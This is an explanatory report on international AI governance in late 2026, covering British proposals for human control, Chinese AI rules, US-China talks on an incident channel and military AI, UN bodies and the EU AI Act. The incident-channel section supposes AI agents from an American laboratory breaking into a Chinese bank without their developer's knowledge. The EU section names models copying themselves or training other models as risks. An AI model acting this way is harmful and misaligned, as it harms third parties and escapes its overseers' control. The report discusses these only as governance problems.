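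| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | A published risk assessment and a telephone line to the government | No |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | Access for the AI Security Institute | Only if the experts can refuse permission |
| AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Medical research, with strict checks on customers | No |

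The guardrails, as 10 Downing Street describes them, include no ban on building any class of system, no limit on compute and no penalty, so a company could comply with all of them on paper and continue its work.

The requirement for human control could nevertheless become close to a hard line if governments enforced it strictly. A law could, for example, forbid developers to train a more capable model until they have proved that people can control it. By the institute's own assessment, no company could currently produce reliable evidence of this for a substantially more capable system, so the law would halt frontier development until safety research caught up. If a shutdown button counted as proof, however, the requirement would stop almost nothing. Burnham has not said who would judge the evidence or what would happen to a developer that failed.

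He wants to negotiate the details as a "Manchester Compact" for G20 leaders to agree at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. If the recent trend measured by METR continues, AI could advance a great deal in the year between the two summits.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives it an advantage over a coalition of willing states. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. A compact strong enough to restrict American companies would need the support of the US president, who has promised to block global rules. Burnham could more easily get agreement on reporting incidents or sharing tests, since American companies and officials already accept some of both.

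British commentators disagree about how much influence Burnham has. The Week quotes The Guardian's Robert Booth, who compared the role Burnham wants with that of Harold Macmillan, the prime minister who acted as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan helped negotiate the 1963 test ban, but Britain had its own nuclear weapons and was a party to the treaty, whereas its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd, thought Britain could gain leverage by building on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and greatly expanding its data centres. That would give it more influence over a treaty but also spread the technology the treaty is meant to control.

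Burnham's immediate commitments are domestic. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the government has budgeted another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defence, testing frontier models, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and some of their suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures should make AI-assisted attacks less damaging, but they put few obligations on the companies that develop the models.

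### China

China's government presents itself as a supporter of global rules. On 28 September its foreign ministry said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk directly with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

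Xi's words are very close to Burnham's, and China, like Britain, has not proposed to outlaw any class of AI. China's policy on open models would make a ban harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once a laboratory has published its weights. In July Xi urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI, and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies. He warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". Many developing countries share that concern, and free models are an obvious way to address it.

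China has some of the most detailed binding rules on AI, mainly for services offered to the public. Under rules in force since 2023, providers are responsible for the content their generative AI produces, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. New rules on services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) describes two of the largest companies preparing to switch off products to comply.

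This suggests that Beijing could enforce a ban on its own companies, though it had not done so by late 2026. The 2023 rules exempt generative AI that a developer does not offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a very capable system for its own research without registering it. China's regulators mentioned the loss of human control in a 2025 safety framework, but the framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

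### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the delegations. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the talks. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

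The United States and China do not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but two days after that report China's foreign ministry was still referring to a dialogue on AI. The difference is harmless while the two sides are only talking, but it would cause trouble in a treaty that banned superintelligence, because the Chinese text would presumably use that word in its usual sense.

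On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. That would help most if it made each side more confident that the other was holding back.

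*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested a more detailed agenda. Negotiators would first agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents each country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report. The commentary also suggested giving more countries a say.

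An incident channel's usefulness depends on details such as when an alert is required. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory break into a Chinese bank on Monday. The laboratory notices strange activity on Wednesday and confirms on Friday that its own agents were responsible. If the rule requires an alert only after confirmation, Chinese officials have four days to conclude that the American government attacked them. Requiring an alert at the first suspicion would shorten that delay, but both governments might receive so many warnings that officials stop reading them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

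The two governments then set 27 November for the next round, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. In an article for the Chinese news site Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested that the round should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. By early December it was unclear whether the meeting had happened, and neither government appeared to have announced a result. According to United Daily News, the original commitment was to meet in the last quarter of the year, so a short delay would not necessarily break it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December.

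At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the presidents did reach one understanding about what AI may do. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had similarly stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

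The Shenzhen understanding is a red line on behaviour, and a weak one so far. VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they still have to decide which actions count as major and how much a person must do. The level of human involvement matters because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike takes part in the decision only formally. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

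A rule of this kind would not restrict general AI even if both countries followed it perfectly. Either country could build a system more capable than all of its military commanders, as long as an officer gave the final order. The understanding is still a useful first step, because both governments have accepted in principle that they should not hand certain decisions to AI to gain an advantage.

### The United Nations

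In September, the day after Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press. Their warnings did not lead to binding limits on what companies may build.

The UN's AI bodies cannot impose limits. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence without recommending particular policies, and governments use the dialogue to exchange views. If the panel reached a clear view on whether people could control a superintelligence, it could help supply the agreed evidence of danger that negotiators lack.

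The UN Security Council can make binding rules faster than states can negotiate a treaty. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every country to ban private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In principle, the council could order all states to forbid private companies to build superintelligence, including states that would never sign a treaty. Such an order would need nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China. A resolution modelled on 1540 would not cover governments' own projects.

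The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which more than 200 prominent people signed, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not reached one and will almost certainly miss the deadline.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the most capable models by law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that would trigger the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

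Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people into harming themselves. From 2 December 2026, an amending law also bans using AI to create sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The AI Act's introduction describes models copying themselves or training other models as risks for developers to assess, but the act does not forbid companies to build models that can do either.

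A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help companies comply with the act, goes a little further. Its safety chapter covers loss of control, and companies that sign it promise not to proceed with a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company sets its own standard, so one that is confident in its safeguards can proceed with a model that another would halt.

The commission does have one power that could work like a ban on an individual model. It can require a developer to restrict a model that poses a serious systemic risk, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Officials would have to show that each model is dangerous, and a company could stop selling a model in Europe and keep using it elsewhere. The act also mostly does not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research and never offers in Europe.
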